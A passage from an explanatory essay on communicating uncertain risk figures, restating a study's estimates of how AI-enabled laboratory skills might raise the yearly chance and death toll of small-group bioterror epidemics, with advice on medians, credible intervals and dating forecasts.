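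The best compromise seems to be a central value followed immediately by its range, with a fuller table for readers who need it. In the experiments, this format reduced trust only slightly. The central value also prevents a common misreading of lopsided ranges. Someone who saw only "1,200 to 305,000" might assume the middle was about 153,000, when Righetti's median is 14,000.

Another option is to keep updating the figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard launched in 2026, publishes several AI models' weekly forecasts of biological and other risks. The models can answer questions about many death tolls and time periods without tiring, which makes it easier to publish a range of estimates. The institute says the best models approach superforecasters' accuracy on its forecasting benchmark, but that is weak evidence of how well they judge very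 rare epidemics. Because the forecasts are updated weekly, the date must be quoted with the number. Nothing prompts people to date the 0.3% from the 2025 survey, and readers of the original coverage may never learn that the median in the institute's later survey fell to 0.2% after forecasters saw the results of the novice trial.

### Righetti's result restated

An improved statement of Righetti's result could read:

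> Suppose a future AI system enabled an additional 10% of science and technology graduates to complete difficult laboratory work and helped them write attack plans that experts judged satisfactory. With no new safeguards, the yearly chance that an individual or group of up to five people causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths would be about 1% (median estimate; 90% credible interval 0.15% to 13%), compared with about 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) without the system. The median estimate of deaths would rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). Just over half of the increase in the chance comes from more people being able to do the laboratory work, and the rest from an untested assumption that more of them would attempt an attack. These estimates exclude attacks by states and terrorist organisations, accidents, and harms other than death.

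The statement gives the totals with and without AI instead of the 12,000 difference because Righetti does not publish a consistent interval for the difference. Subtracting the endpoints of one total's interval from those of the other would not give a valid interval, because the highest draws in the two scenarios may rest on different assumptions.

The central values are labeled medians because a reader who mistook them for averages could make the wrong decision. Suppose a safeguard that halved the deaths in the AI scenario cost $100 billion a year. At the median of 14,000 deaths, it would prevent 7,000, worth about $61 billion, which is less than its cost. At the mean of about 58,000 implied by the intervals, it would prevent 29,000, worth about $254 billion, which is more than its cost. An analyst writing for a finance ministry should add the mean and explain how it was derived.

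The statement explains what drives the increase but not why the estimate is so uncertain. Righetti attributes the baseline's wide intervals mainly to uncertainty about how often people with doctorates become radicalised and how large the worst epidemics might be. An official deciding what to research next would want to know about both.

Few newspapers would print the whole paragraph. A one-sentence version could say that if AI gave many more graduates the necessary laboratory and planning skills, and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of a very small group causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people might rise from about 1.5 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000, although the second figure could easily be ten times too high or too low. This version omits the deaths per year and the exclusions but keeps the condition, the size of the event and the uncertainty with the number.
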